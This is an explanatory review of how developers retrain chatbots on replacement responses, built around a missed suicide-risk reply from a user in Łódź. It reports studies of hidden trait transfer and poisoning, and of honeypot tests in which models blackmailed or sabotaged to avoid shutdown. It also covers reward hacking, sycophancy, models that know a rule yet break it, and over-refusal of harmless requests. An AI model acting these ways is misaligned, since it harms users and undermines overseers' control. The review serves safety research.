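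These figures are close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each setup. The finding still matters for safety repairs, since developers often use LoRA or a penalty to keep a small update from disturbing the rest of the model. In DPO, the constant $\beta$ serves this purpose. When the researchers also selected pairs from an existing preference dataset to favour a hidden bias, a larger $\beta$ made the student pick up more of the bias.

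A hidden trait can therefore come from the choice of responses as well as from their wording. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through a judge's scores, even though the student sees nothing the judge has written. This happened for some combinations of trait and student but not for others. Similarly, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that in a summarising task, a preference for whales was almost always passed on, while a preference for giraffes never was. It also presents a method for detecting and blocking such transfers without harming performance on the task.

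Having a different base model write the responses reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Feng and colleagues still found weak transfer between base models. Transfer is stronger when the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers, probably because those answers keep faint traces of the teacher's preference, which a careful reader can often find.

Filtering may also fail for traits more serious than a favourite animal. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes training a model on records of AI agents at work. Removing the harmful actions from the records did not change how often the trained model misbehaved, but generating harmless records from the start made it misbehave less often.

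The most suspect source of replacement responses is a model built from the same base as the chatbot but trained differently. The helpful-only models that OpenAI used to write responses from a policy may be an example. If such a model shares a base with the chatbot, its willingness to help with anything might pass to the chatbot through replies that are themselves safe. None of these studies tests this, and the later rounds of safety training might well cancel the effect.

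The author's prompt needs the same attention. Context distillation makes a prompt's effects last after the prompt is removed, and it can't be limited to the useful effects. Suppose the prompt contains a leftover line about promoting the company's paid plan. Even if a grader removed every reply that mentions the plan, training on the remaining replies might still make the chatbot slightly more inclined to promote it.

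Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. The record should also include the earlier models whose outputs were used to train that model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains in which each student becomes the next one's teacher, and reports that a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly in later ones. A developer whose chatbot helps write its successor's training data each year is building such a chain.

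## What the retrained model does in new situations

Suppose a developer trains its chatbot on the human writer's reply to the user in Łódź. The model might learn only to ask about suicide and give a Polish number when someone who has been looking for work sees no point in going on. It might learn a style, and sound warm and concerned whenever a user is unhappy. Or it might learn the reason for the reply, which is that an ambiguous message can come from someone at risk, so it is worth asking. All three lessons fit the training example, so the training loss can't show which one the model learned. The replies would differ only in new conversations, such as these invented ones.

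| New message | Model that learned the answer | Model that learned the style | Model that learned the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user in Kenya, after a divorce: "I'm tired of all of it" | Misses the risk, or gives a Polish number | Sympathises but doesn't ask | Asks about suicide and names a Kenyan service |
| A programmer: "There's no point in going on with this library" | Asks about suicide | Offers comfort | Suggests another library |

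Here, "learning the reason" means only that the model's replies to new messages fit the reason, because a developer can test only the replies.

### The same good behaviour, with and without reasons

The most detailed evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who studied AI agents rather than chats with people in distress. Earlier research at Anthropic had found that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. The new study used three such tests, called honeypots because each gives the model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

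This was a failure to carry good behaviour into a new situation. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar scenario with tools, Claude fell back on its pretraining data and continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, the model behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

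The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and a judge model kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model, a reward model used in training from human feedback, worked even less well. The researchers suspect that this model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such scenarios. If so, a grader that works well on ordinary chats may choose poor examples for unfamiliar scenarios.

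The next experiment used context distillation with a values instruction. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, and act openly within society's rules. If it found a rule unjust, it was to argue for changing the rule but leave the final decision to people. Training on responses generated with this instruction cut misaligned actions to about 3%.

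| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, written under a values instruction | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples written under the instruction | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

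The assistant resists the temptation in both the second and third rows' examples, so the difference must come from something else in the text. In one response written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats rules out sabotaging a rival system because that would compromise its own integrity. In one written with the instruction, an AI considers altering performance data and reasons at greater length that this would falsify records, that the measure used to judge it is unfair, and that it should say so through proper channels. The researchers conclude that showing admirable reasoning teaches more than showing the right action alone.

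The number of examples doesn't explain the result, since the researchers got similar results after cutting every set to 8,000 transcripts. But the instruction may also have changed the tone of the responses and what the assistant did after resisting. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a stricter test, which would delete the reasoning from the better responses and train on what remained.

The reasoning in these examples is part of the visible response. Deliberative alignment, by contrast, puts it in the chain of thought.

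### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The last row of the table is the most surprising. In these examples, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks what to do. Anthropic produced the examples in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
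3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude improve the prompt, for instance by removing background that a real user would leave out.
5. Sample a response with an instruction to follow the constitution in the system prompt.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

In one example, a user in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers have started to exploit the delay this causes, and the user asks what the threshold should be. The response doesn't give a number, because the choice depends on details of the grid and should involve the people who run it. It includes a question about why an earlier automatic defence cut off 47,000 customers. It also suggests automating defences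 that are easy to reverse and keeping human approval for those that could cause serious disruption.

Such advice is very different from a scenario in which an AI finds evidence of an affair in an engineer's email. Yet training on 3 million tokens of it worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The study's introduction states that the advice reduced misaligned actions to zero, but its detailed results imply a rate of about 1%.

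Leaving out step 4 raised the figure to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance, while leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, barely better than no training. The unrevised responses also came from a model with a values instruction in its prompt, so context distillation by itself did very little for this dataset. The method worked well on the honeypot scenarios, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

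The final step is critique and revision, using a whole section of the constitution instead of one short principle. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the responses it was then trained on, so their wording would have been fairly typical of its output. The researchers expect newer models could write and revise the response in one step.

A developer could write similar advice for the problem in Łódź. In an invented example, a user asks how to answer a friend who has failed an exam and texted "no point in going on". A good response would point out that the message can be read in two ways, explain why the user should ask the friend directly, and help the user find a service where the friend lives. Advice like this has room for reasons, while a long explanation would be out of place in a reply to someone who may be suicidal. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on such advice would improve the chatbot's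 own replies to people in distress.

### When the test becomes training data

The model trained on the advice data and the one trained on the largest set of test-like scenarios did equally well on the honeypots. But in Anthropic's broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment in held-out audits.

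Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. After Anthropic trained it on the artificial honeypots, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had not been trained on the honeypots.

A test is useful because its result helps the developer predict how the model will behave in situations that haven't been tested. After training on thousands of near-copies of the test, a model can pass by responding to familiar features, such as an AI with a strong goal, a rival system and an opportunity to cheat. It may still behave badly when the temptation looks different, and the test would no longer reveal this fault.

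The same thing could happen with flagged replies. If a developer trains on hundreds of conversations about job searches and tests on a few dozen more, a good score may show only that the model has learned to handle job searches. It would be better to reserve a whole kind of conversation, such as those about debt or bereavement, for testing. Training directly on the fault still makes sense when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues accept it for a specific jailbreak, and a wrong phone number is probably another good case.

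### From agents to flagged chats

A developer with flagged replies can draw only limited conclusions from this study. Anthropic ran it on its own models, mostly mid-sized and small ones, and wrote the constitution, the training data and most of the tests. The main tests give an AI control of tools, and none of the three honeypots involves a user in crisis. The study also has no human-written responses, so it can't show whether a clinician's explanation would have taught the model more or less than Claude's.

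The cause of the improvement in Anthropic's released models is also uncertain. From Opus 4.5 onwards, the company changed its documents, its training examples and its reinforcement learning, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of these changes work.

One of their smaller experiments suggests that reasons are only part of the explanation. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat exercises used in reinforcement learning. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering it, but the model still improved slightly faster on the honeypots. The added text contained no new ethical reasoning, but it made the exercises look a little more like the tests. A developer should therefore also vary the form of its examples. For the case in Łódź, that means including short and long conversations, several languages, and any system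 prompts the chatbot will use.

### Teaching the policy before the examples

A developer can also teach the model its policy first and give the examples afterwards. Anthropic did this by training models on invented documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from questions and answers made from the same text. The benefit remained after Kutasov and colleagues trained some of these models with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

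The documents are meant to change what a model learns from later examples, and *Model Spec Midtraining*, a 2026 study, claims that they do. Anthropic summarises the study as training AIs to understand their model spec, which improves how they generalise from later alignment training. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and chat training.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of this work as closely as the released material allowed. One experiment first trained some models on documents that connected cream cheese with affordability, and others on documents that connected it with America. It then trained all the models on the same chat examples in favour of cream cheese. The documents were meant to make these examples strengthen different values in different models.

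The documents might promote a value by themselves, so the researchers measured how much more the examples did after the documents than without them:

$$\Delta = \big[T(\text{documents, examples}) - T(\text{documents})\big] - \big[T(\text{examples}) - T(\text{neither})\big]$$

Here $T$ is how strongly the model expresses the value. Across six models and two values, $\Delta$ was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginally positive in one, and not statistically significant in five. The largest effects were 0.20 for affordability, in Mistral Nemo, and 0.16 for America, in Llama. Mistral Nemo showed almost no effect for America, and Llama showed none for affordability. Documents can therefore change what a model learns from the same examples, but they don't do so reliably.

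The results on agents were stronger. The table gives the percentage of misaligned actions in the original study and in Baines and colleagues' retest of the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B, original | Qwen2.5 32B, retested | Qwen3 32B, original | Qwen3 32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Examples only | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then examples | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

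For Qwen2.5, the documents made the examples far more effective. For Qwen3, the examples worked well without them and the documents added little.

The benefit also shrank sharply with only a few bad examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples for Qwen2.5 with responses that violated the spec, misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% in a model that had read the documents, compared with 65% in a model that hadn't. With 20% bad examples, the model that had read the documents returned to its rate before training, 67%. It still did better than the other model, as it did at every share of bad examples tested. The original paper's curve is flatter, but it starts at about 50% with no bad examples, whereas the same paper elsewhere gives 5% for that condition.

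This matters to a developer whose grader makes mistakes, because a grader that passes one bad draft in five can easily leave more than 2% bad responses in the training data. Those responses might do less damage than the bad examples in this experiment, which were all written to reverse the spec, because their errors would probably be more varied.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Baines and colleagues also built an artificial game to see what models learn when examples are ambiguous. In the game, the model assigns crews to trading voyages, and it can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter with seven rules about qualifications and taking turns. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

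When the charter later favoured a crew other than the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, and the rate fell to 13%. Only those 164 examples favoured one motive over the other, since the rest were compatible with both. A set of replacement responses would usually contain much more evidence for the right rule.

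The model that had switched to the cheapest crew could still recall the charter accurately in conversation and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning and read its reasoning. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest anyway. Asking a retrained chatbot whether it should check for suicidal thoughts is therefore a poor test of whether it will do so.

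Rules also had a weak effect without examples. In another version, the examples clearly followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven rules. The documents raised GLM's use of the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone apply them. Developers should therefore check that their replacement responses cover every line of the policy. In the three-line policy for the user in Łódź, the instruction to offer an international directory applies only when no local service is known, so the model needs at least a few examples from places without a known service.

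This game is artificial, and the researchers ran most settings only once. They also note that leading developers may have better methods than the public ones copied in the study.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices, a second on documents about AIs that make bad choices, and a third on neither. All three then went through ordinary reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats and agent tasks, the first two copies mostly scored about the same, and on one test of concern for people's wellbeing, the copy trained on documents about bad choices scored higher.

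This experiment used fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a policy. OpenAI also left out later safety training, so the documents had no safety examples to influence, and the result is a weak test of Anthropic's claim. It does show that good scores on questions resembling the training text may not carry over to real use.

Some evidence also supports relying on chat examples. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) found in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* that chat fine-tuning gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the traits they wanted, and that these traits held outside the training distribution.

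### A few hundred good examples

Training a model on bad examples in one subject can make it misbehave in many others, and training it on good examples can sometimes reverse this. Researchers found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and then tried to repair the model (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

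One model had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single doubtful case. The same number of examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though the original fault had nothing to do with health. After longer training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects, but the secure code had also corrected the fault itself.

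To explain this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. They found a feature that is active when the model processes text by toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. The researchers think the model learned many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad code or bad advice strengthened an unpleasant one.

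If they are right, the repair was quick because the model already had a better character to return to. A similar repair is less likely to work for the productivity tip. The chatbot in Łódź wasn't malicious but had missed the second meaning of a message, so a few hundred good examples on other subjects might not help it at all. Wang and colleagues also warn against assuming that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

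Later work found that the repair can be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code, the rate was ten times higher but still only 0.41%, so the repair had removed most of the problem.

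The effect was larger when good and bad examples were in the same training set. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. A developer should therefore test a repaired chatbot on conversations that resemble the original failures as well as on general safety questions. In the case of the user in Łódź, the developer would test long conversations in which the chatbot has been giving practical advice about work.

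The evidence does not settle whether training on human or model writing carries over better to new situations. In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written data. They also found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes suggested suicide to users unprompted, and that training it on harmless human data made this more common. These results are worrying for a developer who plans to train on human text, but the data were not replacement responses written by clinicians.

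Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that training on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably make models broadly misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers made from the same material did. The artificial version changed both the author and the format, so the study can't show which mattered. It does suggest that content written as a chatbot's reply can affect the chatbot much more than the same content in an article.

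### When refusals spread too far

Training on good examples can also change a model's behavior in more situations than the developer wants. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this early. The researchers fine-tuned small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones paired with safe responses. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe responses, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them.

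Between 500 and 1,000 of these examples were enough to make the models much less harmful, with no clear loss on general tests. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious about more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", that resemble unsafe requests only in their wording. It had learned to refuse when it saw certain words, and the training data contained too little to correct this. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that adding harmless requests with alarming words would have helped.

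The form of the training requests also affected what the models learned. The researchers trained some models on questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. Models trained on the questions were more likely to obey harmful instructions later than models trained on the instructions. Asking for an opinion also gave misleading results, because even a model trained without safety examples would usually disagree with a hateful claim when asked what it thought, but would write an argument for the claim when told to.

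These are small models from 2023, and most of the examples were flat refusals, so a current developer shouldn't treat 2,000 examples as a limit. Later work by Mu and colleagues and by Menezes and colleagues suggests that the mix of examples matters more than their number.

For the user in Łódź, the most useful training examples to add would be harmless messages that use nearly the same words. If the data includes the programmer who sees no point in going on with a library, along with a reply that suggests another one, training encourages the model to use the rest of the message as well as the phrase.

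## Cost, checking and keeping up with policy changes

Adding harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones to the training data raises the cost, because each prompt needs a response. A model can write one for a few cents, but a developer also has to write the policy, check the responses and replace old examples when the policy changes. People still do most of that work.

### What 10,000 responses cost

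If people spend 15 minutes on each reply, replacing 10,000 flagged replies would take 2,500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for 16 people.

Hourly pay for AI trainers is hard to pin down. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide from a recruiter of AI trainers, puts the national average at about $31 in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor claims an average of $86 for the experts it recruits. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that on 4 December 2026 the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, advertised pay ranged from $24 to $300.

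The writing would therefore cost $77,500 at the general rate, $215,000 at Mercor's expert rate and $1 million at the lawyers' rate. The expert rate is the most reasonable for conversations about suicide. That rate covers only the worker's pay, so a developer that hires through a platform would probably pay more.

If a model does the writing, it might make four calls per conversation: one to classify it, one to write the response, one to grade it and one to allow for failed attempts. With 2,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call, 10,000 conversations would use 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the job would cost $800, or half that if the developer can wait for batch processing. It would cost $1,600 at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At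 the prices OpenAI listed in September 2026, it would cost $2,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $20 with the much smaller GPT-6 Luna.

These figures could be too low, because some models reason at length before they answer. But even if the developer paid the output price for all 120 million tokens, Astra would cost only $6,000. A developer that runs its own model pays for computing instead, and list prices give a rough estimate of that cost.

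The next table adds the other work, with all labour at $86 an hour. The assumptions are that the policy takes two people a month, that experts check 5% of the responses at five minutes each, and that they label 500 replies at the same rate to tune the grader (Mu and colleagues labelled 518).

| Cost | People write | A model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy (320 hours) | $27,500 | $27,500 |
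| Writing the responses | $215,000 | $800 |
| Labelling replies to tune the grader (42 hours) | None | $3,600 |
| Checking 5% of the responses (42 hours) | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Total | $246,100 | $35,500 |

Writing the responses with a model costs less than half a per cent of what human writing costs, but the whole project still costs about a seventh as much as one with human writers, because nearly all of the remaining money pays for people's time. Economising on the model therefore makes little sense. Switching from Opus to Luna would save $780, but that saving would disappear if the weaker model's mistakes added nine hours to the experts' work.

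Checking 5% of responses may also be too little for either method. Meta's content managers reviewed every response their annotators wrote. At five minutes each, reading all 10,000 would take 833 hours and cost about $71,700, whether people or a model wrote them. A developer who used a model and checked every response would still spend less than half as much as one who used human writers and checked only 5%.

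### Pricing a change of policy

Suppose the developer then adds a rule that the crisis service must suit the user's language as well as their country, and the rule affects a fifth of the examples. Rewriting those 2,000 responses would take people 500 hours and cost $43,000. The model would use 24 million tokens, which would cost $160 with Opus.

Writing the new responses is again only part of the cost. Drafting the rule and settling the hard cases might take 40 hours and cost $3,400. A model has to go through all 10,000 examples to find the affected ones, which costs about $200 in total at one call per example. Experts then check 5% of the new responses for $700. If a model writes the responses, experts also label 100 more replies to retune the grader, for another $700. Including the writing, the change costs about $47,400 with human writers and $5,200 with a model.

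If each policy change costs $5,200, a developer can correct the policy whenever a reviewer finds a gap, but at $47,400 it has a strong reason to put off a useful change, or to leave the old examples in and hope that the new ones outweigh them. The cheap search for affected examples is a weak point in both cases, because the chatbot will still be trained on the old rule through any example the model misses.

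### The people who read the conversations

Writing 10,000 responses by hand also means that people spend 2,500 hours reading and answering conversations about suicide, abuse and violence. In the example above, using a model reduces this to 84 hours of labelling and checking. This reduction is a good reason to use a model even where money doesn't matter.

The work often comes with little support. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, describes low wages, time pressure, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protections among US data workers. It covers data work in general, so it doesn't measure how much harm comes from reading distressing conversations. Some projects have outside oversight. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a large safety dataset, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had an institutional review board approve the human labelling.

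Model writing still leaves some of the burden on people, who may have to confirm that each flagged reply broke a rule. Auditing the results may also be harder per hour than writing the replies was, because a sensible audit concentrates on the conversations that were hardest for the model. A developer should count the hours people spend on this work, spread them among several people and let anyone switch to other work.

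### How far to trust the grader

After a grader passes the responses, people read a sample to see whether they agree with the grader. Cheung and Yang (June 2026) did this in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, where they tried to make small models warmer without making them easier to jailbreak. GPT-4o rewrote existing conversations so that the user was blunt and sceptical while the assistant stayed warm and calming. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the quality of the rewrites, and the researchers then read a random 100 of them.

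| Question about the rewrite | People answered yes | People agreed with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user's message show the intended personality? | 95% | 97% |
| Is the reply warm and de-escalating? | 97% | 98% |
| Does the rewrite keep the original content? | 95% | 96% |

Overall agreement was 97%, which sounds excellent. But a grader that approved everything would have agreed with the researchers 95% of the time on the last question. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

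$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If Claude also approved 95% of the rewrites, chance agreement would be $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and 96% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A grader tends to agree with people less often when it is checked on hard cases, even if it is no worse at the task. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade replies. To check the grader, the researchers labelled replies to prompts on which it had rated two similar models differently, since these were likely to be borderline. They agreed with the grader on 91% of 80 replies when judging whether a response was unsafe, and on 79% of 104 when judging whether the model had refused a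 harmless request. Chance agreement was 50%, so the kappas were 0.82 and 0.58. The 79% is therefore about as good as the 96% in Cheung and Yang's check.

The lower score for refusals matters to a developer that relies on a grader to prevent over-refusal. Partial answers are likely to cause trouble because they can look like either help or a refusal.

Graders also do better with broad questions of safety than with fine categories. Ji and colleagues had people and AI label 265,000 question-and-answer pairs by safety, severity and 19 categories of harm. A classifier trained on these labels judged safety correctly 93% of the time and severity 85% of the time, but got the full set of categories right only 71% of the time. Some categories, such as economic crime and white-collar crime, overlapped heavily, and the human annotators were inconsistent too. If two categories call for the same type of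 response, a developer might as well merge them.

A random audit can estimate how common bad responses are. If experts find 25 in a sample of 500, the true rate is probably between 3.3% and 7.3%, or 330 to 730 bad responses in a full set of 10,000. Even if they find none, the full set could still contain about 60. The sample is much less reliable for catching a rare fault. If 20 of the 10,000 responses give a disconnected crisis line, there is a 36% chance that the sample includes none of them. An automatic check of every phone number against a current list should catch them.

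Auditing the responses cannot replace testing the trained model. Cheung and Yang also trained models on replies that GPT-4o had only made warmer, and two of the four became easier to jailbreak than they were before the training. Their own method made all four safer, but the trained models' replies still need to be read. When a user asked for the best way to torture someone, one of these safer models apologised, claimed not to be sure what the user meant, and offered to help if the user explained. Cheung and Yang present this as a warm refusal, but it would be a poor replacement response under almost any policy.

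### Two kinds of stale data

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons why responses that were good when the developer approved them can later become bad training data. Specification staleness occurs when the developer changes its rules and the old examples still train the model to follow the previous ones. Capability staleness occurs when the examples come from an older, weaker model and training on them lowers the new model's abilities towards those of the old one.

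One reply can have both problems. Suppose an old model wrote the reply to the user in Łódź before the developer added the rule about language. The contact details would be out of date under the new rule, and the rest might be clumsier than what the current model could write. Changing the phone number would fix only the first problem.

Consistency training is one way to keep examples fresh. It suits cases in which a model handles a plain request well but fails when something irrelevant surrounds it. The version closest to ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is called bias-augmented consistency training, and it works like this:

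1. Take a clean prompt that the current model answers well, such as a harmful request that it refuses.
2. Make a wrapped version by adding a distraction, such as a role-play or the user's own wrong opinion.
3. Have the current model answer the clean prompt.
4. Train the model to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt.

The current model writes the replacement responses, so people don't have to. The method can also use a flagged reply. The researchers tested a version with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the answer to the clean prompt is the preferred response and the answer to the wrapped prompt is the rejected one.

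In the case from Łódź, the dozen messages about job applications may have led the chatbot to miss the second meaning of the last one. The clean prompt could be the last message alone, if the chatbot responds to that by asking about suicide. But one of the earlier messages mentions Poland, so cutting them all would train the chatbot to ignore the user's country. The clean version would need to keep the facts that the reply depends on and drop the rest. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a model learns to ignore too much.

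### Old data was not always worse

The DeepMind researchers compared fresh responses with older ones on two problems. The first was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The old responses came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time before training, 81% after training on the old responses, and 89% after training on fresh responses it wrote itself. Training on the old responses also cut its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 66%, while training on its own responses barely changed it. Fresh responses also did better on the four smaller models, apart from one tie on sycophancy.

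The second problem was jailbreaks. The old responses for this problem came from the previous generation of the same company's models. The table gives percentages on one test of jailbreaks and one test of harmless requests that look suspicious.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks: before | Old responses | Own responses | Harmless requests answered: before | Old responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
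| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 3.9 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 81.9 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 69.9 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 87.5 | 73.1 |

For the two Gemma models, the old responses blocked more jailbreaks than fresh ones but caused more needless refusals. For Gemini, they blocked fewer jailbreaks and caused fewer needless refusals. Neither source was better overall, though needless refusals were measured on only 105 harmless prompts. The old responses also lowered all three models' scores on a general knowledge test relative to fresh ones, but by less than two points.

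The researchers suggest that the previous generation may not have been old enough to do much damage. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was also another company's model with its own style, and the evidence on perplexity suggests that style matters too. The experiment can't separate the effect of age from that of style. A developer probably doesn't need to discard good responses just because last year's model wrote them, but it should test them before adding them to a new model's training data.

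The researchers argued that fresh responses prevent specification staleness, but they didn't test this by changing a policy. Just after a rule changes, the current model still follows the old rule, so its fresh responses are out of date too. Consistency training can spread the new rule to more kinds of prompt only after something else, such as a policy in the prompt, has got the model to follow it.

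### Consistency training on the model's own attempts

Training on fixed answers to clean prompts has the same weakness as other off-policy training, because the model never practises recovering from its own bad openings. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this in May 2026. The student answers the wrapped prompt $\tilde{x}$ in its own words. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt $x$, then scores each token:

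$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A large $\delta_t$ means the student assigns a token a much higher probability than the frozen teacher $\pi_T$ does, and training lowers the student's probability for that token. This is close to on-policy context distillation, except that the teacher's prompt usually leaves something out instead of adding instructions.

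Averaged over three models, on-policy training reduced sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while SFT reduced them to 11.2%. To test jailbreaks, the researchers trained a separate attacker against each model. The attackers succeeded on about 12% and 4% of harmful requests against two Qwen models trained with SFT, but on 0% and 1% against the on-policy versions. The third model did about equally well with both methods. These results imply that the SFT models resisted about 95% of attacks on average, although the paper's abstract gives 87%.

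The on-policy method also did less damage to other skills. After SFT against jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on all three tests of general ability, while the on-policy version kept much more of its ability. Some of that gap may come from the learning rate, which the researchers set ten times as high for SFT in the jailbreak experiments.

In a third experiment, the teacher's prompt did add guidance. For a question about a snack of whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, it included the fact that young children shouldn't eat them uncut and an instruction to answer helpfully and not refuse. Without the prompt, the trained student still identified the choking hazard, but it refused to give the recipe. Most parents would have preferred advice to cut up the tomatoes.

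On-policy training is slower because the student has to write new answers throughout. For the sycophancy experiments, three on-policy runs took about 48 hours and cost about $50, while six SFT runs took 2.5 hours and cost about $9. Larger models would cost much more. But at these prices, the extra computing costs less than an hour of an expert's time. So for a developer with flagged replies, the main disadvantage is still that the method leaves no finished responses for a reviewer to read.

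### When a model becomes consistently wrong

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a UK AI Security Institute study published at the machine learning conference ICML, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. Some cheated to get high scores (reward hacking). Others agreed with users' wrong answers, relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, or showed the broad bad behaviour known as emergent misalignment.

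| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Misleading patterns | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

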